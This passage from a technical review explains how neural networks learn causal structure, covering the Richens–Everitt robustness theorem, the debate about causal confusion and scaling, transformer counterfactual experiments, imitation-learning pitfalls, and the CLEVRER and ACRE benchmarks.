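Both systems settle at the same population sizes. But if a warden keeps x at 2, y settles at 3 in the first system, where y eats x and has more food, and at 1 in the second, where x eats y and there are more predators. No number of observations of the undisturbed resting state could distinguish the two systems, but observing the populations before they settle could. Starting from x = 2 and y = 2, y increases in the first system and decreases in the second. Training on how a system changes over time can therefore supply causal information that training on its resting state lacks.

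Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues (2016), in *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models*, extended this approach to systems that never come to rest and to interventions that vary over time, such as forcing one mass to swing back and forth. They note that a real experimenter can only add forces, and that a perfect hold is the limit as those forces become infinitely strong. They also say that they did not aim to derive a learning algorithm. Their work shows that causal questions can be answered from physical laws, but a network must still learn laws that are correct for the altered scene.

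### What robust agents must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions even after many kinds of change to that environment.

In their set-up, the agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. Its payoff, or *utility*, depends on the decision and the environment. Its *regret* is the best possible policy's expected payoff minus its own. An intervention then changes the environment by remapping the values of a variable, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. The change can also be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change was made but can't retrain.

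If the agent has zero regret after every change of this kind, one can reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the payoff. If its regret is small, one can reconstruct an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to the regret, though some weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

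The proof recovers the model from the points where the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether the ball on the tilted table will roll at least 5. A correct "yes" pays 3 and a correct "no" pays 1, so the agent should bet "yes" if the chance is above one quarter. An experimenter announces a plan to set the speed to 2 with probability q, and otherwise to put the ball at distance 0. Setting the speed to 2 makes the ball roll at least 5 only on level tables, which are half of all the tables, so the overall chance is q/2. A perfect agent therefore switches from "no" to "yes" when q passes one half, and anyone who sees where it switches can calculate that setting the speed to 2 succeeds half the time. An agent that relied on the operator's logbook, in which fast balls always roll 3, would never switch.

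The theorem has several assumptions:

- Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the set of environment variables includes all common causes, though the agent need not see them all.
- The decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine the payoff. Making a prediction fits this description, but steering a robot doesn't.
- At least some changes to the environment alter the best decision.
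- The environment isn't one of a set of finely balanced exceptions, which has measure zero. In such a case, for example, a variable might change how widely outcomes vary without ever changing the expected payoff.

The most demanding requirement is that the agent makes good decisions under interventions on every variable in the environment. Those decisions already contain much interventional information, and the theorem shows that this information is enough to work out the effects of all other interventions. It therefore doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem. "Learned a causal model" here means that one can reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store the model in a recognisable form or consult it when deciding.

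The theorem also doesn't show that training produces such agents. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn a causal model does not make training sufficient for learning one. If the training data don't identify the model, as can happen when a network is trained on observations, the agent can't learn it and so can't become robust in this sense. They give the example of a classifier trained on unlimited pairs of features and labels from one setting. Without further assumptions, those pairs don't determine whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, and the classifier needs this information to adapt to changes in both.

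Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replaced changes to the environment with a variety of goals. They study agents that see the whole state of a fixed environment and can achieve sequences of up to n subgoals, with a failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent. By giving the agent choices between two goals, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

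√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent that pursues sequences of 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1 when the true probability is one half. The formula gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only single goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action need not have learned a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random.

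These results concern interventions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version for agents with low average regret and explains why it doesn't extend to counterfactuals. The recovered model gives the probability of each next state after each action, but it doesn't specify how the random influences on one action's outcome relate to those on another's. The earlier example with U and 1 − U has the same problem. The problem disappears when the environment is deterministic and the agent sees the whole state, because no random influences remain.

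### Whether scale removes spurious patterns

Around 2022, AI alignment researchers debated whether training larger networks on more data would be enough. The worry was *causal confusion*, in which a network is wrong about what causes what. A network trained on a fixed dataset learns whatever patterns lower its average error, and these can include spurious ones if part of the system is hidden.

More data doesn't necessarily help. For example, coin-toss films might come from two workshops. In one, half of the tables slope, and balls pushed at speed 2 roll 4.5 on average. In the other, nine in ten slope, and the average is 3.3. A network trained on equal numbers of unlabelled films from both will predict 3.9, which is wrong for both, and more films will only make that estimate more precise. The network needs a label for the workshop or some other clue to the slope.

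The operator's own behaviour is one such clue. In the original logbook a hard push indicates a slope, so a network that isn't given the slope will predict better if it uses the push as evidence, even if it has learned the true law. The pattern disappears when a robot controlled by the network chooses the speed itself, because its choice is not evidence about the table. The people who raised the worry expected this to happen often, since developers train networks on static data and then use them to act.

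One reply is that a network with limited capacity has to compress its data, and so will drop spurious patterns. Each spurious pattern takes up capacity but explains only a little, while a true causal law explains many observations at once. As networks get better at compressing data, fewer ways of doing so remain, and the true law should be among them. A related reply is that a network can infer hidden variables, such as which workshop a film came from, and so avoid mixing different situations.

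Those who raised the worry thought such outcomes were possible but speculative. They answered that training a network on static data can produce candidate hidden variables, but that showing which ones are right requires interventions or labels for the different sources. They also expected hidden variables to keep the training error above zero, in which case patterns that reduce the error would still be useful.

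The tilted table suggests that the compression argument depends on how varied the data are. For the original logbook, compression favours the wrong rule, D = 5 − V, because it is simpler than the true law. A second operator might push hard on level tables and gently on sloping ones. If we add that operator's logbook, and both logbooks record the slope, the data include the two missing combinations, and neither D = 5 − V nor D = 4 − T fits the second logbook. A network could memorise a separate rule for each operator, but the true law covers both and would cover a hundred more with other habits. Compression then favours the true law, because the operators behaved differently enough to show where the other rules fail. If the logbooks omit the slope and nothing else reveals it, adding operators does not guarantee this result.

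Critics of the worry also pointed out that people learn most of their science from books rather than from their own experiments, and that a network trained on a lot of text could do the same, then improve by acting and seeing the results. Those who shared the worry doubted that the network would apply such knowledge reliably in unfamiliar situations. They considered the effect of further training the most important open question, since it might correct the spurious patterns from the first stage or merely replace them with new ones. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* accepts much of the worry but draws a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that developers have been scaling the wrong task, because a system that interacts with the world needs to predict the consequences of its own actions, P(X | do(A)), and a static dataset trains it to predict something else.

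## Small networks trained on artificial causal systems

Researchers can test what a network learns in practice by training it on data from a causal system they invented. Because they wrote the equations, they know the right answers and control exactly what data the network receives.

### Counterfactuals from next-token prediction

Butkus and Kriegeskorte built systems of four variables, V1 to V4. Each variable is the sum of a constant, its own random noise, and a weighted sum of the earlier variables. V3, for example, might equal 1 + V1 − V2 plus noise. The four constants and six weights can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible systems.

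A small artificial language describes these systems. Each line starts with the word DATA or INFERENCE, followed by an arbitrary four-letter code for the system, such as ARTQ. A DATA line records one noisy run in which an experimenter sets up to two of the variables. An INFERENCE line gives a counterfactual question and its answer, without the steps between them. The question contains one or two observed values and up to two changes, and the answer is the correct mean and standard deviation of every variable after those changes. For example, suppose V2 equals V1 plus noise, and in one run V1 was 2 and V2 was 2.3. If V1 had been −1, V2 would have been −0.7, because the noise would still have been 0.3.

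Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these lines token by token. Each of the 300 rounds of training included ten lines of each kind for every system, except that 1,000 randomly chosen systems never appeared in an INFERENCE line. Training therefore included about 3,000 noisy runs of each of these 1,000 systems but no counterfactuals about them.

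On counterfactual questions about the 1,000 systems, the means the network gave were off by 0.016 on average, less than a fifth of the 0.1 step between numbers in the language. A baseline that gave the same average answer to every question was off by 2.237. The network did no better on the systems with worked counterfactuals, where its average error was 0.017. The observed values in the questions ranged from −5 to 5 and were often far from what the system would normally produce, so a network that ignored them would have made large errors.

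Memorised answers cannot explain this result. The codes are arbitrary, so the network could learn the weights of these 1,000 systems only from their DATA lines. It could learn how to calculate a counterfactual only from INFERENCE lines about other systems. It had to combine the two to answer the test questions.

### Reading and overwriting the weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the causal system's weights inside the network. As a transformer processes a line, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear decoder* uses weighted sums of these numbers to predict something about the input, in this case whether a given weight in the system is −1, 0 or 1. The decoders used the activations at the last letter of the system's code, before the network had processed any question.

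Decoders for the first two layers were barely more accurate than random guessing (33%). At layer 7, decoders identified the constant for V1 in essentially every system, the effect of V1 on V2 in 76%, and the constant for V4 in 50%. The network's answers were much more accurate than the decoders', so it presumably stores some of the weights in a form that a linear decoder cannot recover, or computes them only when it reaches the question.

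A decoder can find information that the network never uses, so Butkus and Kriegeskorte also tried changing the stored weights. In system ARTQ, V1 has no effect on V2, so the weight from V1 to V2 is 0. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations in layer 3 until the decoder gave this weight as 1, then ran the remaining layers as usual. The network's answers to a counterfactual question became correct for the altered system. This is good evidence that the network calculates its answer from an internal copy of the weights, although they demonstrate it with only one weight and one question.

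### What the training data supplied

Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that their results challenge the claim that causal reasoning cannot emerge from training on prediction. The results do count against that claim, but they are compatible with the hierarchy theorem because the training data contained much more than associations. The DATA lines recorded interventions, and the INFERENCE lines gave correct counterfactuals for 58,049 other systems.

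Those worked counterfactuals supplied a rule for how the noise carries over, which experiments could not supply in the earlier example with U and 1 − U. Every INFERENCE line keeps the noise unchanged, so a network that learns to predict these lines also learns that rule. The experiment shows that the network could apply the rule to new systems, but not that a network could discover it from interventions alone.

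The systems are also unusually easy to identify. Only lower-numbered variables can affect higher-numbered ones, and each variable has independent noise, so there are no hidden confounders like the tilted table's unrecorded slope. Anyone who knew this could find the weights from observational data by fitting each variable to the ones before it.

### A new system in every prompt

The transformer in that experiment had to store thousands of systems in its parameters. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, instead gave the network a new system in every prompt. The prompt lists up to 50 pairs of numbers that follow the rule y = βx + u, where β is the same for all the pairs and the noise u differs from pair to pair. It then picks out one pair and gives a new value, x′. The network must predict what y would have been for that pair. Because the noise stays the same, the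 answer is

y′ = y + β(x′ − x).

Suppose that β is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 1 and y = 5. The noise must be 3, so if x had been 4, y would have been 11. A network that estimated β perfectly but ignored the chosen pair could not infer the noise. The network therefore has to estimate β from all the pairs, find the chosen pair, and use both to calculate the answer. It has to do this *in context*, meaning that its parameters stay fixed and it infers each new system from the prompt alone.

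Miller and colleagues trained networks on 12.8 million prompts, using the true counterfactual answers as targets. A transformer learned the task almost perfectly. The team also trained three recurrent networks, which read a prompt one item at a time and update a running memory. Two of them learned the task almost perfectly too, and the third learned it less accurately. The transformer needed the fewest pairs.

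They also varied the transformer's design. *Attention* is the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier in the prompt. Networks with only attention layers learned the task, while a network without attention did no better than always guessing the average, because it could not use the pairs in the prompt to produce its answer.

To test the effect of depth, Miller and colleagues arranged eight attention units in one, two, four or eight layers. Deeper networks generally made smaller errors. The single-layer network did no better with 50 pairs than with one, so it apparently learned nothing about β from the prompt. The calculation seems to need several steps, each using the results of the one before.

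Errors also fell as the training data became more varied. A hidden setting determined the typical size of β and of the noise in each prompt, and Miller and colleagues limited how many values of this setting appeared in training. They measured variety by an effective number of values, which equals the ordinary count if all values are equally common and is lower if a few dominate. Errors fell as this number rose, and about ten values were enough for good performance. The same pattern held when the test prompts came from a different distribution of settings.

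The method also works for some non-linear rules. Miller and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can be calculated from the observed pair and the new value of x whenever each outcome, for a given x, could have come from only one value of the noise. They tested three non-linear rules that meet this condition, and the transformer's squared error was between 18 and 71 times smaller than the variance of the answers.

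This condition is not enough if the rule is unknown, since both U and 1 − U meet it. The correct answers used in training determined how the noise carries over, as in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment. Miller and colleagues also assume no confounders.

Their last experiment is closer to a physical simulation, using equations for populations of predators and prey with random shocks at every moment. The prompt contains one history at about 20 points in time, followed by different starting populations, and the network predicts how the populations would have changed from that new start with the same shocks. Transformers and recurrent networks both made progress on this task, and neither was clearly better. Miller and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

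### Learning by experimenting

In both of these studies, the researchers chose the data. An agent that can run its own experiments can look for the information it lacks. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration of this. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, researchers use rewards to train a network on many related tasks until it can learn a new one without further changes to its parameters.

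Each task was a new system of five variables with ten possible links, each of strength −1, 0 or 1. One variable was hidden from the agent and could act as a confounder. The agent had four steps to gather information. The environment then forced one visible variable to −5, and the agent had to choose the variable with the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it chose. Choosing at random earned −1.25 on average, and merely avoiding the forced variable earned 0. The 408 test systems did not appear in training, even with their variables relabelled.

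Dasgupta and colleagues trained separate agents for the three levels of question:

- **Observing.** Some agents could only ask to see natural runs in which a chosen variable happened to equal 5. They earned more than a baseline that knew every correlation in the system and used nothing else. The gain came entirely from cases where the forced variable had a cause of its own, which are the cases where seeing a value differs from setting it.
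- **Intervening.** Others could set a variable to 5 themselves. Overall they did only slightly better than the observing agents, and the difference could have been chance. They did clearly better when a hidden confounder affected the forced variable.
- **Answering counterfactuals.** A third group also intervened, but the final question reused the noise from their last experiment. They had to say which variable would have been highest in that run if the intervention had been different. They did better than the intervening agents only when several variables tied for the highest expected value, so that the noise decided between them.

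The observing agents' success is consistent with the claim that associations alone cannot answer questions about interventions, because their training rewards came from real interventions in other systems. Those rewards could teach the agents what kinds of system to expect. The systems were also linear, with the same amount of noise in every variable. Lampinen and colleagues note about a similar set-up that observational data can reveal the causal structure of linear systems if the noise levels are fixed. An agent that had learned these regularities in training could use them to interpret new observations, although the hidden confounders still limited what it could work out.

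### Learning to experiment from recordings

Dasgupta and colleagues' agents learned by acting and receiving rewards. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to experiment only from recordings of someone else's experiments.

In the main experiment, each episode had a new system of five variables, A to E, with random causal links, link strengths and noise. An expert program set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and measured the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. The network trained only on recordings of such episodes, learning to predict the expert's next action.

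The expert follows much the same experimental routine in every system, so the routine is easy to copy. If the network carries it out in an unfamiliar system, these interventions give it the results it needs to work out the causes there, so training only has to teach it the method.

To test this, Lampinen and colleagues removed one causal link from the training data. D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 causal structures used for training, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test systems, D was the main way to influence E. The network had separate inputs and actions for each variable, so nothing in its design implied that D could behave like A or B.

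The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best action more often than they matched any of four simpler rules. One rule was to repeat the experiment that had given the target variable its highest value, and two others relied on correlations.

Networks that could only observe the test system, without intervening on it, did much worse. Variety in training mattered here too, as the network handled the missing link less well when trained on 428 causal structures instead of 1,277, and did poorly with 195. A network trained only on linear systems still earned more than 75% of the maximum reward on non-linear ones.

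A harder version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each episode, and a signal showed which. The network learned to experiment once on each of those five and ignore the rest, even when those five had never appeared together in training.

These experiments are a limited answer to Pearl's argument. The network learned passively, only by predicting recorded data, yet it learned to find and use causal relationships that were absent from that data. But the recordings contained many interventions, and the network had to make its own interventions at test time. Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can still be much more effective, and that confounding remains a problem for any learner.

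### Explanations when the data are confounded

Another set of experiments used a simulated room containing objects of different colours, shapes and textures. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture. To discover which of the three counted, it could change an object's features, pick an object and see whether it earned a reward. In the final trial, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture. Agents learned this task much more readily if they also had to predict written explanations during training, such as a statement that the object was correct because of its unique shape.

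Lampinen and colleagues then made the training data ambiguous. The correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so three rules fitted the data perfectly, much as three laws of motion fitted the operator's logbook. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape usually chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture usually chose the one with the unique texture.

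The explanations added information that was not in the ambiguous data, and the agents followed whichever feature the researchers mentioned. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide the "reference to the world outside the data" that Pearl said was missing from deep learning. On this view, human text can help a language model choose between rules that fit its other data equally well, but the choice is only as reliable as the people who wrote the text.

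They also turned the room into a text game for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which the correct feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third feature was correct. It could generalise to this new feature only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and it did best with both.

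### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Copying an expert does not always work this well. *Imitation learning* trains a network to do what an expert does, usually by predicting the expert's action from what the expert could see at the time. This method can produce the causal confusion that worried alignment researchers.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car that has a brake indicator on the dashboard. One network learns from images of the road and the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the indicator is on, but the indicator comes on because the driver is already braking.

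Low prediction error can hide this mistake. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 frames at a time. A network that brakes whenever the indicator is on will be wrong when the braking starts and again just after it ends, but right on every other frame. When the network itself is driving, however, it never brakes, because the indicator is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in several standard control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform well, and some never did. In Pong, adding the previous action improved predictions of the expert but worsened the network's own play.

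They cite a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Giving a network the car's past positions made it better at predicting human drivers, but it then drove little more than half as far as a network without them and had almost twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues propose finding the real causes by intervening. They train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act using different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead the network to different actions. In the car, a few drives with the indicator covered would show that the network does better without it.

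### Whether larger networks avoid the confusion

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, report that larger networks and more data reduce this problem. They began with a simplified version of the car. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and three random numbers. The expert brakes only for obstacles. Yue and colleagues measure how far the network has learned this with a score,

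c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on).

If the network brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second, c is about 2.2. If the probabilities are reversed, c is about −2.2. A perfect network would have an infinite score.

The simplest network, which had no hidden layers, could represent the right rule but made no progress towards it, so the problem was how it learned. The networks with hidden layers all learned approximately the right rule, and the deeper ones learned it faster.

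The recordings show which rule is right. When an obstacle appears, the driver brakes while the light is still off, and when the obstacle disappears, the driver stops braking while the light is still on. These moments are rare, but they are inconsistent with braking for the light. Depth can help a network use such evidence only if the data contain it, and the operator's logbook does not.

Yue and colleagues trained networks with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to play more than 40 video games from recordings of people. The networks saw the screen and the player's previous actions, so they could do well in training by repeating what the player had just done. Removing the previous actions would have prevented this, but it made the play less human-like.

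The score c requires knowing the right causes, which is impractical for a whole video game, so they used a different measure. They replaced about half the frames in a recording with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of actions unchanged, and measured how much the network's predictions changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A network that only copied previous actions would score zero.

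The scores generally rose with the size of the network and the amount of training data, except with the smallest dataset, which had about 30 million frames compared with about 500 million in the full dataset for this experiment. The largest network also had the best average scores in two test games that Yue and colleagues built.

This is good evidence that larger networks relied less on copying previous actions, but weaker evidence that they learned the right causes. The measure shows only that the screen affects the network's actions, not which part of the screen does, so a network that braked for a light on the screen could also score highly. The scores even kept rising after the networks began to *overfit*, when further training made their predictions on new recordings worse.

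In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) still call causal confusion a "standing hazard" of imitation learning, and describe a case that they argue no amount of data would fix. To improve a large robot-control model without retraining it, they have a human operator take over when the robot is about to make a mistake. A small additional network learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the model's intended action.

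If the small network sees the model's planned action, it can cancel that action exactly and substitute its own. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction then becomes equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, which is too hard for a small network with few examples. They solve this by hiding the planned action from the small network. With two hours of human data, their method raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53.3%.

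This differs from the brake-light problem. With enough data and a large enough network, learning the operator's whole action could work well. The proof shows that training does not push the small network to build on what the larger model has learned, and more data does not change this. Guo and colleagues note that some researchers attribute many supposed cases of causal confusion to distribution shift, since a network's own mistakes lead it into situations that the expert never encountered. Both explanations are partly true of the car, because the network learned the wrong cause, but the mistake became serious only when the network started driving.

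### Questions in training and in testing

For each study, the table compares the questions in the training data, including any answers or rewards the network received, with the questions in the tests. Predicting an expert's actions from recordings counts as association, and choosing actions counts as intervention.

| Study | Level in the training data | Level tested |
|---|---|---|
| Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Interventions in every system, and counterfactuals in all but 1,000 | Counterfactuals in those 1,000 systems |
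| Miller and colleagues | Associations in each prompt, with counterfactual answers as targets | Counterfactuals in new systems |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, observing agents | Associations, with rewards from interventions | Interventions in new systems |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, intervening agents | Interventions | Interventions in new systems |
| Dasgupta and colleagues, counterfactual agents | Interventions, with rewards for counterfactual answers | Counterfactuals in new systems |
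| Lampinen and colleagues, five variables | Recordings of an expert's interventions | Interventions in systems with a new causal link |
| De Haan and colleagues | Associations between what an expert saw and did | Interventions, as the network acts for itself |
| Yue and colleagues | Associations between what an expert saw and did | Interventions on what the network sees, and its own play |
| Guo and colleagues | Associations between what an operator saw and the corrections made | Interventions, as the robot acts with the learned corrections |

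## Questions about colliding objects

Most of the networks in those experiments received the variables of a causal system directly, as numbers or symbols. A network given a video first has to find the objects and work out how they move. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) tests whether networks can do this and then answer questions about causes. It contains 20,000 five-second simulated videos of objects colliding on a flat table. A program generated more than 300,000 questions about them.

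### Videos, questions and scoring

Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, made of metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. All objects are the same size, and no two in a video look the same, so a question can identify any object by describing it.

A program builds each scene by starting with one moving object and adding a second whose starting position and velocity will make the two collide. It adds more objects in the same way, which creates chains of collisions, and discards any scene in which the same pair collides more than once. A physics engine then simulates seven seconds of motion. The video shows the first five seconds, and the last two provide the answers to questions about what happens next.

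There are four types of question:

- **Descriptive** questions (about 220,000) ask about something visible in the video, such as the shape of the last object to enter. The answer is a single word.
- **Explanatory** questions (about 34,000) ask which objects or events were responsible for a collision.
- **Predictive** questions (about 14,000) ask what will happen after the video ends.
- **Counterfactual** questions (about 37,000) ask what would or would not happen without one of the objects.

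Yi and colleagues do not say how they computed the true answers to the counterfactual questions, but they could have rerun each simulation without the object.

For explanatory questions, an event counts as responsible for a collision if it comes earlier in the chain of events that led to it, even if the collision would have happened anyway. This rule is easy to program but does not always match what people mean by a cause, so *CLEVRER-Humans* (2023) uses human descriptions and judgements of the events instead.

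All questions except the descriptive ones are multiple choice, with two options for predictive questions and up to four for the rest. More than one option can be correct. **Per-option accuracy** is the share of options judged correctly, and **per-question accuracy** is the share of questions on which every option is judged correctly. A network that judges three of a question's four options correctly scores 75% per option but zero per question. Guessing gets half the options right but only about 10% of counterfactual questions.

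All the objects in CLEVRER have identical physical properties, as Patel, Gokhale and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRIPP-VQA*. This makes its counterfactuals simpler, because a model doesn't have to infer hidden mass or friction from the original run. Abduction involves little more than working out where the objects were and how fast they were moving. The model then makes an ordinary prediction from a scene with one object fewer.

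### The results of 2019

Yi and colleagues trained several existing networks on the videos, questions and answers. The table shows two of these networks and a hybrid system that the researchers built. The scores are per question, except those for the descriptive questions.

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.2% | 8.1% | 25.5% | 10.3% |
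| Network that sees only the question | 34.7% | 13.6% | 23.2% | 3.1% |
| MAC (V+) | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| NS-DR (hybrid) | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |

MAC (V+) did best on counterfactual questions among the end-to-end networks, which learn to go from the video and question to the answer without hand-written rules. It also received the outline, colour, material and shape of every object. Without that information, its counterfactual score fell to 13.7%. Another network, TVQA+, did slightly better than MAC (V+) on predictive questions but answered only 4.1% of the counterfactual ones correctly.

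Yi and colleagues concluded that the networks needed to represent the scene as separate objects, and that they lacked any component for modelling how objects move and how one collision causes another. They built NS-DR, short for Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning, to supply both. It has four parts:

1. One network finds the objects in each frame and labels their colour, material and shape.
2. A *dynamics network* predicts how the objects will move. It treats the scene as a graph, with objects as points and possible interactions as links between them.
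3. A third network translates the question into a short program.
4. Hand-written code runs this program on the observed and predicted events and returns the answer.

To answer a counterfactual question, the code deletes the object and its links from the graph, and the dynamics network predicts how the remaining objects would have moved.

NS-DR's scores only partly support the diagnosis. Its largest gain over MAC (V+) was on explanatory questions, which are about collisions shown in the video. These questions don't require predicting unseen motion, so much of its advantage there must have come from the hand-written logic and the extra training labels for objects and programs. Yi and colleagues attributed NS-DR's lower counterfactual score to the difficulty of predicting motion accurately over long periods.

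### Aloe

A year later, researchers at DeepMind did much better without hand-written logic or a separate dynamics network. Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, describe a network called Aloe. It answers a multiple-choice question as follows:

1. A network called MONet divides each of 25 video frames into eight regions, which roughly correspond to objects. It summarises each region as a list of 16 numbers, called an *embedding*. MONet learns to do this from the images alone, without labels.
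2. Aloe turns the words of the question and of one answer option into embeddings too. All these embeddings go into a transformer, along with an extra one that will collect the answer.
3. In each of the transformer's 28 layers, *self-attention* updates every embedding with a weighted mixture of the others. A cube in one frame can therefore draw on information about the same cube, or about a sphere it is going to hit, in any other frame.
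4. A small network converts the extra embedding into the probability that the option is correct.

During training, Aloe also hides the embedding of one object in each frame, and the transformer has to reconstruct it from everything else. The training loss is the error on the answers plus 0.01 times the squared error of this reconstruction.

Aloe got 75.6% of counterfactual questions right, against 46.5% for DCL, the best hybrid system at the time. It also scored 96.0% on explanatory questions and 87.5% on predictive ones. Ding and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Aloe to see which ones mattered:

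| Version of Aloe | Counterfactual accuracy per question |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6% |
| No reconstruction of hidden objects | 68.7% |
| Attention within each frame, then between whole frames | 55.1% |
| Features from a grid of image regions instead of objects | 32.4% |
| Ordinary network layers instead of self-attention | 9.9% |

The result for image regions supports Yi and colleagues' view that networks need to represent objects. It is less clear whether Aloe learned to simulate motion. Hiding one object per frame while leaving objects in neighbouring frames visible worked best, although Ding and colleagues had expected the transformer to learn more about motion if it had to reconstruct objects several frames away from any it could see. When they had a version of Aloe predict the end of a video, it produced the right objects but only the beginnings of the right movement.

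The reconstruction task helped Aloe most when labelled training data was scarce. Trained on half of the labelled data, Aloe scored 37% on counterfactual questions with the task and 13% without it.

### Causal induction with the Blicket machine

Ding and colleagues also tested Aloe on *ACRE* (2021), which is based on an experiment from developmental psychology. A machine lights up if at least one of the objects on it is a "Blicket". Each problem has its own Blickets and shows six images of different objects on the machine. The network must then predict whether a new combination would light up the machine, with "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as the possible answers.

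Suppose the machine lights up with A and B on it, and again with B alone. B must be a Blicket, but A may or may not be, so whether A alone would light up the machine is "undetermined". A network that relied on correlation would predict that it would, because the light has come on every time A was on the machine.

On problems of this kind, Aloe scored 94.5% when the test images had a different number of lit machines from those in training. The best earlier system, a hybrid called NS-OPT, scored 16.1%. Overall in this test, Aloe scored 93.9% and NS-OPT 67.4%. Aloe was clearly weaker only at combining indirect evidence from several images, where it scored 71.2% and NS-OPT 88.4%.

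Ding and colleagues say that this result dispels the notion that neural networks can only find correlations. The result does show that Aloe learned something better than counting how often an object and the light appear together. But the training answers came from the machine's true rule and included "undetermined" wherever the evidence was insufficient. Aloe learned to apply that rule to new objects, much as Miller and colleagues' transformer learned to apply a rule to new pairs of numbers. Aloe did not have to discover the rule from unlabelled observations.

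### Learning from answers and learning from motion

The same distinction matters in CLEVRER because Ding and colleagues trained Aloe on the correct answers to counterfactual questions as well as the other types. Those answers describe what happens when someone removes an object, so they give the network information about interventions that the videos alone don't contain. Aloe's score is good evidence that a network can learn from answered counterfactual questions to answer new ones about other videos. The answers were not enough by themselves, since MAC (V+) also trained on them and scored only 25.1%.

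NS-DR's dynamics network was trained without such help. In an appendix, Yi and colleagues explain that they trained it to minimise the squared error between its predictions and what happened next in videos from which nothing had been removed. The network also predicted whether two objects would collide, but a version that used only the predicted motion scored almost the same on counterfactual questions, at 42.0%.

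NS-DR is therefore the closer test of Pearl's claim about systems that learn only from observations. It scored well above guessing, although the removed object had hit nothing in nearly half of the counterfactual questions. Training on undisturbed motion gave it at least some ability to predict altered scenes.

This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the theorem's argument does not apply to a fully visible scene with fixed laws, and CLEVRER comes close to that case. NS-DR also had human help with the causal part of the question, because its programmers wrote into the code that removing an object means deleting it and leaving the laws unchanged.

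### Simulating only what changes

Much of NS-DR's error came from simulating events that the removal could not have affected. *Think before You Simulate*, by Ishay, Yang and colleagues, gives an example with five objects. The cyan object hits the green one at frame 30, green hits blue at frame 55, and purple hits cyan at frame 100. Without the blue object, nothing would have changed until frame 55, when green would have kept moving instead of hitting it. Purple and cyan would still have collided at frame 100, as they do in the video.

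A simulation that started from the first frame missed that collision because small errors had built up. Ishay and colleagues instead draw a graph of which collisions affected which objects. Their program copies each object's recorded motion until the removal could first have affected it, and simulates only what comes after. In the example, this preserved the collision between the purple and cyan objects and also found a new one between the green and orange objects.

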